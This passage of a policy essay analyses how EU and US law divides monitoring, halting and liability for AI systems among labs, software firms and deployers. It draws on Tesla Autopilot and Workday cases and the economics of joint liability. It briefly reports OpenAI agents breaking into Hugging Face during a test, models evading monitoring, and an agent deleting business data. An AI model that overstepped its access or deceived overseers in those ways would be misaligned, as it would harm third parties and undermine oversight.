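Elsewhere the Code comes close to a duty to halt. A signatory should proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, then reassess the risks before proceeding. This reassessment is the closest thing to a restart rule in the EU's system, but the signatory carries it out itself, and it covers only systemic risk.

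### How duties move to another company

The European Commission's *Article 25*, a copy of the amended provision, gives three ways for another company to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

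If the insurer puts its own brand on the agent that sells its policies, it may become the provider under the first rule. The insurer and the software firm can still agree by contract that the firm will carry out the provider's duties. The third rule is easier to trigger by accident. Suppose the insurer buys a general office chatbot and a manager sets it up to assess applicants. The insurer then has to meet all the duties of a provider, including tests and technical documents, even though it did not make the chatbot and can't inspect how it works.

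A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for when it assessed the system, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes its purpose. A routine update therefore need not count if the software firm states in its first assessment that it will fine-tune the agent on each new model from the lab, and sets out the tests each version must pass. The EU's Product Liability Directive uses the same term to decide who pays for harm.

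The Act is less clear about what happens when the lab updates a hosted model and the agent changes through no action of the software firm. Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so read literally, it might make the lab the provider of an insurance agent the lab doesn't know about. I doubt any regulator would read it that way, but the Act does not rule it out.

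When another company takes over as provider of an AI system, the first provider loses that status for the system but must still help the new one. Under the 2026 amendment, this help should include, where relevant, technical documents good enough to check the system against the Act, the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. The first provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many makers of general chatbots will be tempted to add such a sentence to their terms. An employer whose manager turned one of these chatbots into a high-risk system would then have every duty of a provider but no right to help under this rule.

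As a supplier, the lab has a separate duty to agree in writing with the software firm on the information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply with the Act. The Act exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so the rule seems to cover open-weight models too. It is hard to see how a lab could make a written agreement with every firm that downloads its model, unless a standard licence is enough.

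The amendment also made breaches of these duties subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A small software firm can cite these penalties when a large lab ignores its requests.

### The one-third test

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of a new model, with duties under Article 53 and perhaps Article 55. The Commission set the test in guidelines that it announced in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A modifier becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power that went into the original:

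threshold = ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

For a model that took 3×10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. A fine-tune of 10²¹ operations is 10,000 times too small.

It can still be a lot of training. A common approximation puts the operations needed at six times the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, times the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10²¹ operations are enough for

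10²¹ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 billion tokens

That would be about 1.7 million insurance applications of 1,000 tokens each. Training on that many old decisions could completely change which applicants the model accepts, and a smaller fine-tune could teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The software firm would need to train on about 17 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

A firm can work out before it starts whether a modification will cross the computing-power threshold, and small businesses don't have to document a model they have barely changed. If a modifier does cross the threshold, its duties cover only the modification. But the danger of a modification depends on what it does to the model, and computing power only measures how much work went into it. The Commission calls the figure indicative, so it could in principle consider behaviour as well, though a fine-tuner who stays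 thousands of times below the threshold is unlikely to expect this.

The software firm is still the provider of a high-risk system because of what the agent does, whatever the size of the fine-tune. The gap is for people who modify a model without giving it a high-risk purpose. For example, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model and publishes the result on Hugging Face could fall below the one-third threshold and outside the high-risk rules.

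### The missing guidelines

In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a list of planned guidelines that also includes guidelines on substantial modification.

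Neither set appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Commission did publish its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July, shortly before those obligations took effect. It may be dealing with the most urgent rules first, since Article 25 now doesn't apply until December 2027. But companies are already signing contracts for 2028, and if a lab and a software firm disagree about who must test an update, they have little official guidance to settle the dispute.

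### American laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The model in the example above, trained with 3×10²⁵ operations, would count as a systemic risk in the EU but not as a frontier model in California.

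A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The EU's Act is weaker on internal use because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. However, a lab must inform the European Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced.

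SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. Like the Joint Commission's rule against retaliation in hospitals, it covers only people within one organisation, so it does not protect an engineer at the software firm who wants to report the lab.

California's SB 53 contains no general duty to halt. A developer that promises in its framework to stop in certain conditions has to keep the promise, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it focused on the largest models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, which he signed the following year, also focuses on the largest models but does not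 require developers to be able to shut them down.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It also requires published frameworks, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An outside auditor could question decisions such as OpenAI's choice to continue its tests, but an annual audit would come too late to stop any particular decision.

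None of these three laws gives the insurer or the software firm any duties. That is defensible for catastrophic risk, because a software firm with thirty employees can't assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But it leaves ordinary faults to other laws, such as those on insurance and discrimination.

### How quickly companies must report

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
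| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice, systemic-risk models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious security breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days |
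| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

These are upper limits, and under the European rules companies should report sooner if they can. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the Commission's draft covers only reports about high-risk systems, not the separate reports that labs make about systemic-risk models.

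Whether a company has 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident matters less than when that period starts. It generally starts when the company becomes aware of the incident or decides that one has occurred. OpenAI received alerts in June and early July but connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face only on 20 July. Under a 72-hour limit starting that day, a report on 23 July would have been on time. A company that investigates its alerts slowly therefore gets longer to report, and the reporting period may never start for a company that doesn't investigate them.

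The attack might not have been reportable in California. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute whether the attack met any of these conditions for deception.

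### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, including those about insurance. Deployers would have had to review each system every year. A developer that learned of discrimination from its own tests or a deployer's credible report would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its other known deployers.

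That last duty is a good idea because one insurer's discovery would have reached the others, but the frontier laws don't include it. Ninety days is far too long, though, because the large insurer's agent would wrongly refuse another 12,960 people in that time.

The law never took effect in that form. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and letting people ask for human review. An applicant who knows she has been wrongly refused will have a better chance of getting the decision corrected, but the law relies more on her to notice the error.

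### What nobody has to watch or stop

Even after December 2027, the EU's rules will leave the lab poorly informed about ordinary faults. The lab must give the software firm information about the model, and the insurer must report trouble to the firm, but the Act does not clearly require the firm to pass those reports on to the lab. If twenty insurers use agents from twenty different firms, each firm may see a slight rise in refusals, and no company has a duty to combine the figures.

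The lab also does not have to repair such a fault, because Article 20 places the duty to correct, withdraw or disable a high-risk system on the system's provider. The software firm can return to an earlier version if the lab still offers it. Otherwise, the firm may have to disable its agent and wait. Only a contract would oblige the lab to keep the old model running or to fix the new one.

Platforms that only host models have no general duty under the Act to look for dangerous ones or remove them, even though they can often cut off many deployers at once. Copies of open models get even less oversight. A lab that signed the Code should keep monitoring a model's systemic risks after releasing its weights, but nobody has to monitor each altered copy, and recalling them all would be impossible.

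The rules on restarting are the least detailed. The insurer must suspend an agent that may be dangerous, and the software firm must correct it, but Article 26 does not specify who decides whether the insurer can restart it or what evidence that person needs. Unless a regulator has stepped in, the insurer can decide alone, even under pressure from underwriters who object to the extra work.

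## How liability changes the incentive to monitor and stop

A regulator may check a company's monitoring once a year, but a company that expects to pay for the harm its AI system causes has a reason to look for faults every day. How strong that reason is depends on how the law divides liability. If the health insurer, the software firm and the lab each expect the others to pay most of the damages, each may decide that better monitoring isn't worth the money.

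### Two companies and one harm

Suppose an AI system causes an average of $100,000 of harm a year if no one monitors it. The developer can spend $30,000 on monitoring that reduces the harm by $40,000, and so can the deployer. If both monitor, the harm falls to $20,000 and the total cost, including $60,000 of monitoring, is $80,000. If only one does, the total is $90,000, and if neither does, it is $100,000. So both should monitor, but whether they will depends on who pays for the harm.

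| Who pays for the harm | What a company saves by monitoring | Who monitors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays half | $20,000 | Neither | $100,000 |
| The developer pays everything | Developer $40,000, deployer nothing | Developer | $90,000 |
| Whoever fell below a set standard of care | $50,000 or $60,000 | Both | $80,000 |

With a fixed split, a company whose share of the bill is *s* saves *s* × $40,000, so it monitors only if

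*s* × 40,000 > 30,000, or *s* > ¾

Two companies can't both bear more than three-quarters of the same loss, so no fixed split makes both act. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), showing that when the members of a team divide their whole joint result among themselves, no division gives all of them enough reason to make the best effort. One solution is to make the companies' payments add up to more than the loss. If each company had to pay for the whole harm, one to the victims and the other as a fine to the state, each would save $40,000 by monitoring, so both would do it.

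The last rule in the table is negligence, under which a company pays only if it was careless. If the developer monitors and the deployer doesn't, the deployer pays for all $60,000 of the remaining harm. If both are careless, they pay $50,000 each. In either case, a company can avoid paying anything for the harm by spending $30,000. Steven Shavell explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) that strict liability, which makes people pay even if they took care, gives each of several independent parties too weak an incentive to take care when they split the damages. A negligence rule avoids this problem because a careful party pays no damages.

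In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980), a paper on accidents with several wrongdoers, William Landes and Richard Posner add that two parties should not always both take care. If the developer's monitor and the deployer's would catch exactly the same failures, paying for the second would waste $30,000, and the law should make whichever company can monitor more cheaply liable. The example above assumes that the two monitors catch different failures, as a lab's software and an insurer's medical underwriter probably would.

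Under the negligence rule, however, the victims bear the last $20,000 of harm because both companies were careful. The law can avoid this by making the companies compensate victims whether or not they were careless, and dividing the bill between the companies by fault. If both monitor, they split the $20,000, so each spends $40,000 in all. A company that skips monitoring while the other monitors would pay $60,000, so both still have a reason to monitor. The victims are no worse off.

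### What a negligence rule requires

A negligence rule works only if courts can tell who took care. In the example, a deployer that skips its monitoring risks a $60,000 bill, but skipping is still cheaper if the chance that a court will notice is below one-half. Companies may also spend money on the care that is easiest to prove. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist, and a court that looked only at such records would have found almost all of them careful. Detailed duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, help by giving courts a standard for judging a company's conduct.

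The companies must also be able to pay damages. A software firm that has only $25,000 to lose won't spend $30,000 to avoid a larger damages bill. Compulsory insurance, which Trout proposes for developers, can fix this if the premium depends on how well the firm monitors.

Liability also depends on victims suing. Someone whom the health insurer's agent wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake. If only one in ten such people sues, the companies expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm.

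Monitoring also produces evidence that can be used against the company doing it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let their cyberattack test continue, and California's lawsuit accuses the company of missing or ignoring such signs. Without monitoring, there would have been no alert. If courts ask only what a company did about the warnings it received, they reward companies that arrange to receive few. To avoid this, courts have to treat the lack of reasonable monitoring as carelessness in itself.

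### One defendant for the whole loss

Joint and several liability lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim and a rich defendant are each 1% at fault and a poorer defendant is 98% at fault. The victim bears $1,000 for her own fault and can claim the remaining $99,000 from the rich defendant. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant would owe only $1,000, and the victim would have to seek the other $98,000 from the poorer defendant, who may be unable to pay.

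The rich defendant can then usually claim money back from the poor one. If both can pay, the final division and the incentives may be the same under either rule. The rules differ when one defendant is bankrupt, has disappeared or was never identified. Joint and several liability puts the risk of an unpaid share on the other defendants instead of the victim.

This can seem harsh on a lab that was 1% at fault, but it gives the lab a reason to care who uses its model. The lab might require the software firm to carry insurance, or ask for evidence of monitoring before it lets the firm sell agents to insurers. It might also turn away small customers who would have used the model safely.

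Many American states apply joint and several liability only to defendants above a certain share of fault, often half. A defendant's liability can then depend on whether the court adds someone else's fault to its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares because the employer was vicariously liable. The total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer could be liable for all the damages. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, they could add its share to the deployer's in the same way.

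### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries must apply the 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software is a product, even when customers use it through the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

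| Company | When it is liable | A way out |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Its model was a defective component that made the agent defective | Prove that the fault came from the software firm's design or instructions |
| Software firm | The agent was defective, even if the fault was in the lab's model | Prove that the fault probably arose after the sale, unless it came from software the firm still controlled |
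| Insurer | It commissioned the agent, sold it under its own name or substantially modified it | For a modifier, prove that the fault was in a part it did not change |
| Cloud platform | It counts as a distributor, and no liable company in the EU can be found | Name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month |

Fine-tuning will make some of these defences hard to prove. A mechanic who replaces a car's brakes can show that they didn't touch the steering, but a firm that fine-tunes a model may slightly change all of the model's behaviour. The firm would then struggle to prove that a fault lay in a part it had not affected.

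The Directive extends liability for as long as a product remains within the "manufacturer's control". This includes the ability to supply updates, as well as updates from someone else that the manufacturer has authorised or agreed to. If the software firm's contract lets the lab update the model automatically, the firm is probably liable for a defective update that it never tested. The firm therefore has a good reason to insist on a fixed version and test each new one before switching. A manufacturer is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, provided that supplying it was within its control.

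A company can therefore reduce its liability by giving up control, much as a surgeon could under the captain of the ship doctrine. A lab that can change a hosted model is liable for faults that develop later. A lab that has released open weights and can't change the copies can more easily argue that it isn't responsible for later faults, though it can still be liable for faults present from the start. If it released the model free and outside any commercial activity, the Directive doesn't apply to it. A software firm that builds such a model into a commercial agent would then be liable for the model's defects.

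The rules on evidence encourage companies to keep records. If an injured person has a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose what it knows. If the defendant doesn't comply, or if its product lacks the logging that the law requires, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology's complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the injured person may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

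The Directive could make a company slightly more reluctant to stop an agent. Courts must consider a recall when they decide whether a product was defective, so a software firm's lawyers may worry that switching off the agent will look like an admission. The Directive's introduction says that a recall should not create a presumption of defectiveness. American federal courts go further and generally don't let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove a defect. The worry is small compared with the cost of further injuries, but a company deciding under pressure may give it too much weight.

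Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and the one that pays can recover from the others under national law. If national courts divide the cost by fault, as in the combined rule above, both the lab and the software firm have a reason to monitor, but neither may have one if courts simply split the cost in half. The Directive also lets a manufacturer that uses a small software company's component agree not to recover money from that company. This protects start-ups but removes much of their financial reason to look for faults, since they would then pay only if a victim claimed from them directly.

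The Directive's biggest limitation is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination alone. Most people whom the insurer's agent wrongly refuses would therefore get nothing under it, even if they paid a large hospital bill themselves. Someone who put off treatment and became seriously ill would have a claim if she could link the illness to the refusal.

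ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives another example of the gap. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses themselves. The Directive would not help them recover the money from the agent's maker.

The law also gives the insurer little reason to stop a faulty agent that it bought ready-made, because the insurer is not the manufacturer. If the insurer sees warnings and keeps using the agent, an injured applicant can still recover in full from the software firm or the lab, but she would need another law to claim from the insurer.

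### The directive the EU withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims of that kind. It covered fault-based claims under national law against both developers and deployers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, they could also have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI's harmful output. An applicant who showed that the insurer had neglected its oversight duties might then not have had to prove how that neglect led to her application being refused.

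The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that support the Commission's president disagreed about the withdrawal in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and wants the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. She argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that the manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force.

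Neither argument quite addresses the gap in the law. The Product Liability Directive already makes the manufacturer pay if an AI system injures someone as an exploding charger does. Kokalari is right that the AI Act contains many duties, but the fines for breaking them go to public authorities, not to an applicant with a hospital bill.

Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a business, the damage was to systems it used for work, and OpenAI was running a test. The Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, and mostly for harm from products already on the market or in use. Hugging Face could have sued under other laws, but it would probably have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault.

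The disagreement doesn't completely follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, includes Axel Voss, a centre-right German, among the members of Parliament who have pointed to gaps in the law. According to Stanciuc, even OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. But the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough, and the Commission had not revived the proposal by the October debate.

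### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has divided fault between the maker of an automated system and the person supervising it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

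Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that a jury had cleared Tesla in an earlier case over a fatal Autopilot crash after hearing that the driver had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so nobody could blame them for trusting the car.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. These are ways to monitor a human operator and to stop the car when the operator fails. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million out of $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages,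 which are meant to punish and deter.

Florida uses proportionate liability in cases like this, so the other $86 million, approximately, was McGee's share. He had already settled, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and few individuals could pay close to that amount. Under joint and several liability, Tesla might have had to cover much of it.

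In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the accident. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla's appeal and calls this kind of liability an "innovation tax". The Chamber argues that a manufacturer punished for leaving out extra safety features may decide not to offer any. It also warns that automatic braking for objects beside the road could make cars brake unnecessarily and cause other crashes.

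The warning about false alarms is reasonable, but it applies to only one of the three features. Checking that a driver is looking at the road doesn't make the car brake. The argument about innovation depends partly on how the total bill compares with the harm. Without punitive damages, Tesla would pay a third of what the jury thought the harm was worth. In the earlier example, a company that pays a third of the bill would have to spend $30,000 to save about $13,000, so it does nothing.

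With the punitive damages, Tesla pays about 1.9 times the harm. A company that expected to pay that much every time would spend up to $75,000 to prevent $40,000 of harm, which is wasteful. But if victims won only half of the cases in which Tesla was partly to blame, it would pay about 94% of the harm on average, which would give it close to the right incentive. Nobody knows what proportion of these cases victims win, so we can't tell from the size of the award alone whether it is too high.

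Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce what Tesla owes in total to about $170 million, or 1.3 times the harm. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the court should remove the punitive award because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The appeal was pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

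The case also shows how hard it can be for a court to find out what a system did. Tesla had said that some of the crash data didn't exist, but an outside researcher found it. Without the researcher, the jury might have had to judge Autopilot with less of the data the car had recorded. In August 2025, Tesla argued that the court had rejected the accusation that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Electrek reports that in October the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations.

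### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Mobley, who applied for jobs through it, says that its recommendations discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. American employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the prospective employer, so Mobley argued that it was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf.

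In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this argument to proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited people.

The case has grown since then, but it is still at an early stage:

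- In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people with age-discrimination claims proceed as a group, which may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).
- In March 2026 she ruled that the federal law on age discrimination protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports.
- In June she let claims under California's employment law go ahead, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe the order.
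- In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the end of the case, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

No court has yet held Workday liable or decided whether its software discriminated. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) wrongly describes the case as one in which a court held a company liable for deploying AI, when Workday is the vendor and has not been held liable.

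If Mobley's theory succeeds, it will put liability on a company that is well placed to monitor. A vendor that serves thousands of employers can compare their figures, as the software firm could for its insurers. At present it may prefer not to compare them, because the results could become evidence against it. A vendor that expects to pay for discrimination anyway has more reason to find it early.

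But Mobley's theory depends on delegation, so a vendor could try to avoid liability by having a human approve every rejection, even if that person never disagrees with the software. Courts would have to look at how often people overrule the software. Even when a vendor is liable, the employer could still be liable for the decisions it delegated.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions deals with this more directly. In discrimination cases, it divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Hilbert would extend the idea to everyone who shapes an AI system, from whoever chose its goal to whoever should have supervised it after release. Each one's responsibility would depend on how specific their intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. That would help a court identify everyone involved, but Hilbert accepts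 that it remains unclear what share each should pay when many people build one system. Dividing liability would encourage a company to take more care only if doing so reduced its share.

### When jurors blame the AI

Courts can't make an AI system pay, because it is not a legal person, but people may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues studied this blame in an online experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI agent that deleted business data.

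Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned one of several sets of legal rules and could change their answers while a calculator showed who would pay.

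Of the 190 participants who passed the researchers' checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Participants did this more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm, in about 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. The degree to which they saw AI systems as human made little difference.

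When the AI could no longer bear fault, the deployer often didn't take over all of the AI's share. Three participants had first divided the fault in the manuscript case the same way, but each changed the division differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One raised all three in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
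| One shifted blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Some of the blame went to the wrong party in 71 of 97 answers (73%) if the deployer should be responsible for everything its AI does, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if it is fair to raise everyone's share in proportion. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame, because the higher one includes people who only raised every share in proportion. The higher figure is still the relevant one for a victim who thinks the deployer should pay for what its AI does.

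The last row of the table shows how this could weaken the deployer's incentive to prevent harm. If the harm amounts to $100,000 and the deployer pays only its own share, it owes $30,000 instead of $55,000, so it saves less by preventing the harm. The victim loses $25,000 instead of $10,000 for her own supposed fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect the victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but it would not restore the money she loses when they blame her.

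One objection to joint and several liability is that jurors who know about it might change their findings to protect a defendant or enrich a victim. In the experiment, jurors rarely moved a party across the point where the payment changed sharply. The jurors who did gave other reasons, so a judge might find such changes hard to detect.

Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to agree with one another, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. The cases also had no separate developer, so the experiment can't show how people would divide blame between a lab and an insurer.

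### What contracts can change

Nguyen and colleagues leave that division to contracts, because developers and deployers are usually companies that can negotiate who bears which risk. In these contracts, an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The lab might promise to pay if its model causes the software firm to lose a lawsuit. A liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other, often to the fees paid over the past year.

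Suppose the software firm pays the lab $50,000 a year and their contract caps claims at that amount. An injured applicant wins $500,000 from the firm because of a fault in the lab's model. The firm can recover $50,000 from the lab and bears the other $450,000, even though the lab was better able to prevent the fault. If the applicant sues the lab instead, the cap doesn't apply to her, because she never agreed to it. The lab could owe her the full $500,000 and might try to recover most of it from the firm under an indemnity.

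Under the Product Liability Directive, neither a contract nor a national law can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person for the harms the directive covers. It would not allow a cap like the one in Wisconsin that left Lewis with a third of his damages. The companies can still shift the loss among themselves afterwards, as far as national law lets them, so the company that a court orders to pay may not be the one that finally bears the loss.

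This can help or hurt. In the first example, if the developer is liable for everything, the deployer has no reason to monitor, which costs the developer $40,000 a year. The developer could pay the deployer $35,000 to spend $30,000 on monitoring, and each would be $5,000 better off. Both companies would then monitor, although only the developer is liable. The developer would need to check that the monitoring took place, so the contract should give it access to reports or test results.

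A badly written indemnity has the opposite effect. If the insurer promises to cover all of the software firm's losses, the firm has little reason to repair the agent quickly. It would be better for the firm to cover losses from faults in the agent, except losses that continued because the insurer ignored a warning or skipped an agreed check. The firm would then pay for losses caused by slow repairs, and the insurer would pay for those caused by its delay in stopping the agent. An indemnity is also limited by what the company giving it can pay, so a promise from a start-up with $25,000 can't replace insurance.

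The company with the most bargaining power will usually write the contract terms, even if another company could better prevent the harm. A small software firm may have to accept a large lab's liability cap or find another model. The firm still has some leverage, because the cap does not bind injured people outside the contract. If the lab knows that an applicant harmed by the software could sue it directly for the full amount, it may prefer to pay for the firm to do better testing.

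The applicant may have accepted the insurer's terms when she applied, and those terms might limit her claims against the insurer as far as consumer law allows. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, had no contract with Tesla or McGee about the car that hit them.

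## Which surgical rules carry over, and a worked division of duties

The rules that replaced the captain of the ship doctrine mostly give each task to someone who can do it. That approach suits the health insurer's AI agent, because the lab can withdraw a faulty update but may never see the refusals it causes.

They also suit work that needs several kinds of expertise. The lab, the software firm and the insurer couldn't check one another's work very well, much as a surgeon can't easily check an anaesthetist's.

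### Where the comparison weakens

A surgical team shares a room, so the surgeon hears immediately when a nurse says a sponge is missing. But an underwriter's warning about the lab's update has to go through the software firm first. The right to speak up does little good between companies without a named recipient and a deadline.

An operation also has only one patient, so a technician who holds it up for no good reason delays one person. A lab's model may have 5,000 customers. If each of them could stop it for everyone, and each did so by mistake once every ten years, the model would go down 500 times a year. A customer's right to stop the model should therefore cover only its own use. But having many customers helps with monitoring, because they can pool their figures.

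Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses need licences, which they can lose, and they owe duties to the patient as well as to their employer. AI companies have no common licence of this kind. The closest equivalent applies inside insurers, where a Washington state law that took effect in June 2026 lets only licensed health professionals refuse advance approval for a treatment on grounds of medical necessity, according to the National Law Review. That law doesn't cover applications for insurance, and the engineers who built the insurer's software need no licence. American insurance regulators plan a registry of companies that supply models to insurers, but the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the regulators did not design it as a licensing system.

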